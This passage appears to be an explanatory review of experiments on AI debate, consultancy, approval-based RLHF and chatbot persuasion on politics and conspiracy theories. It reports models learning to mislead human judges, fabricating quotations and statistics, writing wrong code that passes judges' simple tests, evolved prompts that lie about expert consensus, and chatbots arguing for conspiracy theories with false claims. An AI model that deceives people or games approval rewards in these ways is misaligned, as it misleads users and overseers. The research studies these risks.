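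This flat result supports the suspicion that Khan and colleagues' agreeable judge caused part of the decline they found. At a win rate of 50%, credulity does not limit a judge's accuracy, so this judge had room to improve. Removing the credulity stopped the decline, but persuasion without an opponent still did not make the judge more accurate.

### Hearing both sides

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two cases directly, and can read each debater's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues added two intermediate protocols to separate the effects of these differences. The accuracies below are averages over all the saved versions of the models.

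| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate readings whose results are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy gains 4 points over single consultancy because the verdict averages the judge's confidence after reading each case. For example, a judge might be 60% confident in answer A after reading the case for A, and 80% confident in answer B after reading the case for B. A judge who read only the case for A would choose A. But 80% confidence in B means 20% confidence in A, so the average for A is 40%, and the judge chooses B. Averaging also cancels any tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, since each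 answer benefits from it once.

Double consultancy puts the same speeches in a single transcript, which adds another 3 points. The judge can weigh one quotation against another and see whether an argument that seemed strong by itself still seems strong next to the opposing one.

The last 2 points are harder to explain because debate differs from double consultancy in two ways. Debaters can reply to each other, and they were trained in debates, whereas the speakers in all three forms of consultancy were trained to win single consultancies. An experiment with one-turn debates separates the two explanations. With only one simultaneous turn, neither debater can reply, and a debate looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy. The only remaining difference is how the speakers were trained.

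Arnesen and colleagues trained new models for this format. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Training against a rival therefore produced more informative speeches, even though the debaters never answered each other.

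### Why replies added little

The judge did no better after two-turn debates than after one-turn debates. Accuracy rose with debater strength in Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debates too, so the lack of replies probably doesn't explain why Radhakrishnan found no effect.

The replies suggest a reason. In the debate about why a family is travelling, both debaters begin their second speeches by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. One then claims that the story mentions no financial motive, and the other claims that it mentions no religious or humanitarian one. A judge who can't read the story can't check either claim, because verified quotes can't prove that something is missing from the text. A reply that quoted a decisive new line would help, but a good opening speech could have quoted that line already.

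In this experiment, the opponent helped mainly by supplying the other side's evidence and by making some kinds of argument less rewarding during training. Refutation, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had emphasised, contributed little. This complicates the usual answer to worries about manipulation, which is to rely on the other debater to point it out. Michael (2024) gave that answer in *Empirical Progress on Debate* when an audience member asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would make them manipulative. If judges get nothing from the replies, that protection may be weak, and rules that the judge enforces directly, which Michael also suggested, would matter more.

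The limited value of replies isn't specific to small models or stories. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested more recent models on programming and logic puzzles, where one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the later replies did not measurably change how well the judge did. But the critic had already seen the solution before writing its opening, so it could point out an error there. This suggests that one round of criticism is enough, whereas the one-turn debates on QuALITY improved without any criticism of what the opponent had written.

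Neither experiment rules out that refutation could help. The QuALITY debaters were weak, and stronger ones might write replies that expose a specific mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved no training, so it did not test whether the prospect of a reply would discourage a model from making false claims during training.

### What training taught debaters and consultants

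The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitation-trained debater's, whereas consultants used 70% fewer quotes after training. The drop for consultants varied so much between speeches that it was barely statistically significant. In the fully trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first, although its instructions asked for new material.

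The consultant thus became more convincing while offering less evidence, even though the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent prevents this, because a debater that relies on unsupported assertions looks weaker than one that quotes, and so loses. A consultant has no opponent, so it can keep any habit the judge rewards.

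A habit of this kind can work equally well for right and wrong answers. Repeating a claim, for instance, takes no more effort when the claim is false. Quoting, however, favours whichever side the story supports better. Radhakrishnan's results fit this account, since the amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant and stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show that quoting caused the different results.

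Arnesen and colleagues also had a second judge, GPT-4o without special training, assess the same speakers to check whether the models had learned to persuade people and models in general or just the judge they trained with. For debaters, the win rates given by the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so versions more persuasive to one judge were almost always more persuasive to the other. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that much of what they learned worked only on the judge they trained with.

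Two things weaken this comparison. Both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses, so debaters might do well with GPT-4o by exploiting an error that both judges make. A test with human judges would avoid this problem. An untrained judge may also agree with most consultants regardless of quality, as GPT-4-Turbo did. The consultants' win rates would then vary little, which could by itself lower the correlation. A test with a different sceptical model would avoid that.

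### A small effect from a small model

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the improvement in judge accuracy as modest, which seems right. Four points is a useful gain for a method that needs no answer key, but it is smaller than the gain from switching from single to double consultancy, which only requires asking for a second case and showing the judge both.

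The gain is statistically unlikely to be due to chance, but it might not appear on another task, since all the questions came from one dataset and the text was hidden from the judge. An expert overseeing a more capable model would face a different problem, because they might be able to see the evidence but find it too difficult to follow. Arnesen and colleagues say their setting may be a poor proxy for differences in reasoning ability.

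The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was much better at reasoning than the debater, Llama-3-8B. Debate is meant for the opposite case, in which the debaters are more capable than the judge, and a small model may not be able to construct the arguments that would mislead a large one. Arnesen and colleagues mention the possibility of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater builds a case so long and complicated that the opponent can't find the flaw.

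Some evidence suggests that the gain was not limited to easy questions. When Arnesen and colleagues asked the imitation-trained debater which answer it would prefer to defend, it chose the correct one 66% of the time. On the questions where it chose wrongly, the judge was still right after 65.7% of debates, compared with 56.7% of single consultancies, and the judge's accuracy still rose as the debaters improved. The judge's own skill at reading evidence probably accounts for some of this result.

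The trend also might not continue. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that more training would raise accuracy further, but they stopped after two rounds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports later reinforcement learning in which accuracy on held-out questions levelled off after about 40% of training and then stayed near its peak.

Michael, one of the researchers, also notes that the experiment made the supervisor more accurate. The goal of debate is to use that supervision to train a model whose own answers are more accurate, which the experiment did not do. He expected that training to need human feedback on the scale that companies already devote to RLHF.

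### Evolving strategies for persuasion and for truth

These experiments don't show whether rewarding persuasion is better than rewarding correct answers directly. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared the two on QuALITY in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They changed the prompts that told debaters how to argue and left the models' weights alone. The debaters and the judge were all Qwen2.5 models of the same size, with 7, 32 or 72 billion weights.

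Reedi and colleagues started with seven families of five prompts each, including rationality ("You use statistics to win debates"), authority, emotional appeal and deception ("You lie"). In each generation, the prompts competed in a tournament, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote new variants of the survivors. The exception was inept persuasion, a control family in which the researchers kept the worst prompts instead. Keeping the families separate prevented one style from taking over. After 20 generations, the researchers evaluated the 15 highest-rated strategies.

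When Reedi and colleagues optimised for persuasion, they rated each prompt on how well it won debates. When they optimised for truth, they rated pairs of prompts on how well the two debaters together led the judge to the correct answer. They describe the objective as the only difference, but the model that wrote new prompt variants was also told to make a single prompt more persuasive in the first case and a pair more truth-seeking in the second. Those instructions could explain part of any difference in results.

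In this experiment, "generalisation" refers to the gap between judge accuracy on the questions used during evolution and accuracy on new QuALITY questions. A large positive gap means the strategies worked much better on the training questions than on the new ones. The experiment did not test whether the strategies worked on other tasks. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest sets of questions.

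| Model size | 3 questions, persuasion | 3 questions, truth | 100 questions, persuasion | 100 questions, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −2.27 | 11.67 | −0.37 | 0.22 |
| 32 billion | 1.52 | 3.33 | −0.29 | −1.90 |
| 72 billion | −7.11 | 2.59 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

The headline result, a 13.94-point advantage for persuasion, comes from the smallest model with three training questions and three test questions. Persuasion had the lower gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and question set, which also included sets of 5 and 10 questions. With 100 questions, the differences were much smaller, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a lower gap under truth optimisation.

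A small gap is also roughly what one would expect. Selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it can't favour strategies for happening to produce those answers on the training questions. A strategy that nobody had optimised would probably also have a gap near zero. Accuracy on new questions is a better measure of whether a strategy is useful, and Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or exceeded truth optimisation on that measure. This result is more interesting because optimising for persuasion doesn't use an answer key, but it doesn't show that competition taught the models to reason better.

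They also found a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's rating and judge accuracy on new questions. This agrees with the trend that Khan and colleagues found, but it comes from a single run of the smallest model with 10 questions. The strategies included the deliberately inept ones, which would lose debates and inform the judge badly. A group of strategies like these can produce a strong correlation even if the good ones hardly differ.

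In one run with 100 questions, rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The evolved deception prompts told the debater to present itself as the leading authority and to claim that experts overwhelmingly agreed with it. The judge's instructions asked only which point of view seemed right and did not mention verified quotes, so the judge had little protection against such claims. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective, because it can reward deception, and propose combining it with truth optimisation where correct answers are available.

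## Training for human approval on the same questions with no opponent

A debater's speech has to look better than its opponent's. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to answer QuALITY questions without an opponent. The model chose an answer, argued for it, and was rewarded based on how likely people were to approve. After training, people accepted its answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be right, and people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

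### Rewards that stand in for people

Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward instead. For the reading task, they started with Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' experiment. They then used reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from human judges. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies to their prompts.

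The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. These people wrote 2.4 tests on average, all with simple inputs. In training, the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

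People then judged the models' output from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could look at the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Wen and colleagues had already dropped recruits who were very inaccurate, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

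### Approval rose without correctness

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses these results, puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reward.

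An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers, partly because judges could say they were unsure. That counted as rejecting the answer, so an unsure judge was marked wrong whenever the model was right.

If about half the reading answers were right both before and after training, the figures also imply that training with the task-specific reward led judges to accept wrong answers about 22 percentage points more often and right answers about 10 points less often. With the general reward, judges accepted wrong answers about 17 points more often and right answers about 2 points more often. The estimates for wrong answers differ from the table's row because Wen and colleagues calculated that row using only the questions both versions got wrong, about 100 of the 250.

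Error rates rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. The judges didn't become lazier either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. Correctness rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under approval training, so reinforcement learning itself did not make errors so convincing. But the reading model's arguments did not improve, and they often left readers unsure even when its answer was right.

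### Convincing errors

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. Asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, the original model argued in general terms that publishers would have more money. The trained model supported the same wrong answer with what looked like long quotations full of figures about savings to national economies. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. A judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree with the model.

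The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and even judges who checked the story found these hard to dismiss. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, so judges could easily see that something was wrong.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the judge caught only the original model's error. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (small, named pieces of code that each do part of the work).

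The programming judges could check the evidence by running the code. This did not protect them because they wrote simple tests, and training had rewarded programs that pass simple tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

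### A speaker that saw only part of the story

The most serious objection is that the speaker could read only a small part of each story during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although QuALITY stories average about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. The reward model was given none of the story. On most questions, then, the speaker could only guess, and the reward model could not detect invented evidence.

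Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward and again found that the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The released version from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the speaker and the reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and told the reward model to trust only verified quotes. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%.

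When Chandna and colleagues shortened the speaker's story and hid it from the reward model again, but kept their other changes, correctness stayed close to chance. Access to the full story therefore accounts for most of the improvement. They say reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, but they define it as reward rising while correctness falls. That definition excludes a speaker that becomes more convincing while still guessing, which could mislead people just as badly.

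The rerun had no human judges, so it did not test whether people accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. It also covered only the general reward, although the task-specific reward model lacked the story too. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues consider this less extreme than the problem in the reading task and did not retrain the programming model. The programming result is therefore less doubtful, but nobody has shown that it holds in a corrected setup.

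According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was deliberate and realistic, and that Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the whole story either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, because busy people do approve answers about documents they haven't read, but a weaker defence of cutting the text given to the speaker, because an assistant answering questions about a document usually has the full text.

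The dispute matters because Wen and colleagues present their setup as a standard use of RLHF, in contrast to experiments that deliberately induce deception. They did not tell the model to deceive or show it examples of doing so. But training a model on questions it usually can't answer, with a reward model that can't check its answers, makes bluffing likely. The reading result is good evidence about those conditions but much weaker evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about the effect of that incentive in practice.

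### How the debate experiments differ

The table compares the reading task with the debates of Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues.

| | Approval training | Debate experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None | Argues for the other answer |
| Choice of answer | The speaker chooses | Researchers assign it |
| What the speaker reads | A few hundred tokens of the story | The whole story |
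| What the scoring model reads | The argument, without the story | Arguments and quotations, without the rest of the story |
| What the final judge reads | The argument, with the story for three minutes | Arguments and quotations, without the rest of the story |
| Quotations | Nobody marks which are real | Software marks which are real |
| Score used to optimise the speaker | Predicted approval of one answer | The judge's estimated or actual confidence in the speaker's side |

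Letting the model choose its answer probably made little difference, because it was right about half the time both before and after training. Training for approval might have led it to choose correct answers more often if it found the truth easier to defend. If it nearly always gave the same letter, as in the rerun, it was right by chance, much like a consultant.

Access to the story should have helped the judges, so it can't explain why they did worse. They couldn't read a whole story in three minutes, but they could search it for a quotation.

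The scoring model had not read the story, but that cannot explain the result by itself either, because the scoring models in the debate experiments had not read it, though they could see which quotations were real. Khan and colleagues scored each candidate argument against only a stock reply, so their selection process was close to rewarding approval of a single speaker, except that the quotations were checked and the speaker had read the story.

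Those two differences could explain much of the harm. Debate can favour the right answer if the story contains better evidence for it and the speaker can find that evidence. A speaker that sees only the opening of a story often can't find it, and if nobody checks quotations, inventing evidence works equally well for either answer. An opponent with the same shortened text might not have helped much, because it would have had to guess too.

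The lack of an opponent could also have contributed to the large rise in errors. In the earlier experiments, making consultants more persuasive did not reliably make judges more accurate, even though the consultants had the full story and verified quotes. But those results don't show how much of the rise here came from having no opponent, because this experiment also used a shortened story and unchecked quotations.

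The corrected rerun shows that training for predicted approval can improve correctness without an opponent. But its reward model had access to the whole story and could check the answer directly, whereas debate is meant for cases where the judge can't. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train lone speakers and debaters with the same model and reward, then vary story access and quotation checks one at a time.

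### Time limits, small models and later evidence

The results may also depend on the time limits. Careful readers answer most QuALITY questions correctly, so judges with more time would presumably have caught many of the errors. Wen and colleagues argue that their limits were reasonable because Chatbot Arena users may spend only about a minute on a comparison. But they did not vary the time or the judges' ability, so their results don't show how quickly the harm would shrink with closer checking. They also asked judges only whether an answer was correct, and more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

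Both speakers were small models with about 7 billion weights and are now several generations old. A stronger model could find the right answer more often, leaving less reason to bluff, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot. The rerun supports the first possibility, though only with another small model, and did not test the second.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on Marketplace, a different test from QuALITY. The share of replies with the highest satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. The trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. This supports the concern that higher approval can come with less honest language. However, the paper did not measure judge accuracy, so it can't show whether people made worse decisions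 as a result.

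## Making chatbots more persuasive about politics

Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for predicted approval of its answers. Hackenburg and colleagues instead optimised chatbots for how far they moved people's political opinions. Each chatbot argued alone for an assigned position, as a consultant does.

The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In total, 42,357 different people took part, and the reported total of 76,977 participants counts people again if they joined more than one experiment. Each person rated their agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for up to ten turns (nine minutes on average), and then rated the statements again. The 707 issues came from areas such as healthcare, immigration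 and the economy, and the positions the chatbots defended were balanced between left and right.

When the researchers contacted people again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained.

### Imitating successful conversations and selecting replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to train models to imitate the replies in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

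The second method was the version of best-of-N described earlier, in which a reward model, here based on GPT-4o, picked each reply from 12 candidates (20 in the third experiment). It differed from selection in debate mainly in the scoring. Khan and colleagues' scoring model was given information about which quotations were real, whereas the political reward model was trained on real people's reactions and was given no information about which claims were true.

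The researchers tested both methods, separately and together, on two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Without either method, a conversation moved opinions by 7.3 percentage points on average. Selection with the reward model added 2.32 points. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Combining the methods gave no detectable further benefit. With selection, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

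Imitation may have failed because a conversation's success depends partly on the listener. Someone easy to persuade could have changed their mind after a mediocre argument, and copying that argument would not make a model more persuasive.

Selection also helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but only by 0.63 points on average, from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so it could not switch from, say, telling a story to presenting statistics. The researchers expect a wider choice would have made selection more effective.

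### Changes in persuasion and accuracy

The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and claim accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
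| Instruction to use fabricated information (larger Llama model) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The largest drop in accuracy is between two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI trained them for its own purposes and has not fully described how their training differed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether persuasion was one of the aims. Selection with the reward model is the only successful attempt in the table to optimise for persuasion. It lowered accuracy by about two points, much less than the drop between the versions of GPT-4o.

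Imitation made the Llama models more accurate, perhaps because they picked up some of the older GPT-4o's accuracy along with its style. Many of the conversations they copied came from that model, whose claims were more accurate than those of the smaller Llama.

Persuasion and accuracy sometimes increased together. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same basic training in conversation, the larger models were more persuasive and more accurate. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to create a model added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Larger models presumably know more, so they can find better arguments without making things up. A trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is therefore more likely when a model has to become more persuasive without learning anything new, such as when a reward model chooses among its replies.

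Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of chatbot, instructions, training and personal information would persuade people most, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30.0% of the claims were inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint), compared with an average of 16.0%.

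The accuracy figures depend on an automatic fact-checker. It agreed well with two professionals, but they checked only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The comparison does not show whether the fact-checker was equally reliable for the newer models, where the largest drops in accuracy occurred.

### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. Their best evidence comes from randomly varying the chatbots' instructions. Some chatbots were told to tell stories, some to appeal to the listener's moral values, and some to ask about the listener's views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions that led to more checkable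 claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but plausible values ranged widely, from 0.09 to 0.99.

The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The share of accurate claims was 62% with the instruction and 78% without it. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops in two experiments. The researchers did not establish why accuracy falls when a model makes more claims. Perhaps it uses the best-known facts first and has to rely on more doubtful ones when it needs many.

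The number of claims seems to explain some of the gains in persuasion much better than others. The 500 most persuasive conversations contained about 17 more claims than average. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for roughly 5 of their 6.5 extra points of persuasion. But using the reward model to select replies raised the Llama models' persuasion by 2.32 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points. This calculation is rough because the value of a claim may differ between models, but it suggests that the selected replies were more persuasive for other reasons. They may have contained better-chosen claims or sounded better.

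Selection also favoured evidence in the reading-comprehension debates, but there the judge could see which quotations were real. In the political conversations, a false statistic could be as persuasive as a true one if the listener didn't realise it was false.

### Whether false claims were more persuasive

A model might make more false claims because they are persuasive, or because it makes more claims of every kind. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to present facts, but it was no more persuasive and, if anything, slightly less.

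This supports the idea that falsehood is a by-product, but the test was weak. Telling a model to invent evidence raised its inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points, which might have had little effect on persuasion even if lies worked very well. The researchers also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that, after adjusting for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. This comparison covers a wider range of accuracy, but the conditions also differed in other ways.

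Optimising for persuasion can produce more false claims even if they are no more persuasive than true ones. A reward model that gives no credit for truth won't score a reply lower because it contains a false claim. If false claims are only a by-product of the training, the problem looks easier to fix, since a chatbot could in principle become more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

### Limiting a chatbot to a debater's pace

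A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence about quantity. It compared chatbots with debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Both argued for positions on British policy in text conversations. The chatbots averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

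The chatbots were more persuasive than the debaters, even after coaching that let the debaters practise against the chatbot and read what it would have said in their place. The researchers then made the chatbots write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The chatbots' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

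The limits affected more than the number of claims. Shorter replies also leave less room for explanation, and slower replies give the listener more time to think of objections. Listeners' ratings suggest that information mattered most. Under the limits, ratings for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much.

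The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they made only four or five afterwards. Yet they were as persuasive as chatbots that made 12. Either the debaters chose better claims or they made up for the difference with other skills.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was nearly unrelated to whether the listener thought the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This helps explain why a persuasion score, which is based on listeners' reactions, does so little to discourage false claims.

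### Whether persuaded people were better informed

Neither experiment tested what listeners knew afterwards. Multiplying the averages from the first experiment gives a rough estimate of what people heard. A person in one of the 500 most persuasive conversations heard about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average conversation. That is about three times as many accurate claims and more than seven times as many inaccurate ones.

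Whether this leaves someone better informed depends on which claims they remember and believe, and on what the chatbot left out. Asking people how much they learned isn't enough to find out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people felt they had learned more from more persuasive chatbots, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with this feeling as accurate ones.

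Because the policy questions had no correct answers, the results also can't show whether greater persuasiveness helped the better-supported side more than the other. The average effect on opinions could be the same whether a chatbot became equally good at defending both sides or became better only at defending the stronger one.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories come closer to having known right answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The researchers' automatic fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory was nearly always on the right side.

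This is similar to consultancy, except that the outcome is a change in belief instead of a verdict. If truth gives a lone speaker an advantage, the chatbot should have moved people further when it argued against the theories. In the first three of the four experiments, the chatbot was GPT-4o. The researchers removed its safeguards in the first, used the standard model in the second, and told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100, and the share of the chatbot's claims that the fact-checker rated as clearly false.

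| Speaker | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the two sides could be due to chance. If every theory were false and half the participants heard each side, the average participant would have ended up 0.75 points further from the truth in the first experiment and 0.5 points closer in the second. The chatbot changed many people's minds without making them much more accurate as a group.

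The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. Arguments for a theory more often produced a small change, as if people had accepted that it might be true.

A fourth experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved beliefs substantially in both directions. Claude and Grok moved people slightly further when arguing for the theories, and Gemini moved them further when arguing against. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and usually argued against them instead. People assigned to hear GPT-5.2 argue for a theory ended up believing that theory 14 points less.

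The three models that complied made false claims at very different rates while arguing for a theory: 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. But Claude raised belief the most, by 23.2 points, and Gemini the least, by 16.1. The models differ in many other ways, but in this comparison more frequent false claims did not go with greater persuasion.

These experiments tested whether the truth has an advantage at a given level of persuasiveness. Costello and colleagues did not train or select for persuasion, so their results can't show whether that advantage would grow or shrink as a chatbot became more persuasive. They also chose undecided participants, and people with firm opinions or more knowledge of the subject might respond differently.

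### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

Instructing the chatbot to be truthful gave the case against the theories the advantage it had lacked. That case remained about as persuasive as before, while arguing for the theories lost roughly two thirds of its effect. With half the participants hearing each side, the average person would have ended up about 3 points closer to the truth.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot sometimes changed sides. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and often it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the chatbot's case for the theory was still only 64% as persuasive as it had been without the instruction.

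Discouraging false claims weakened the case for conspiracy theories, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that adding false claims made no difference to political persuasion. The results may differ because most political positions have plenty of true facts in their favour, so a speaker can do without false ones. A false theory has fewer true facts to support it, so its defender may need to invent some.

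The instruction may also have made the chatbot argue less forcefully, as well as more accurately. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in favour of a theory. These raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly as much as the average conversation. If the chatbot had persuaded people mainly through false claims, these conversations should have been less persuasive. But the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and some theories may be easier to defend with true statements.

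Even the truthful chatbot raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average. It could emphasise suspicious facts, leave out their context, or combine true statements to imply something false, much as a consultant can mislead a judge with verified quotes.

### What people would share and how corrections worked

The truth had a clearer advantage in what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Costello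 and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, perhaps because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. Participants did not publish their posts, so these figures measure only stated intentions.

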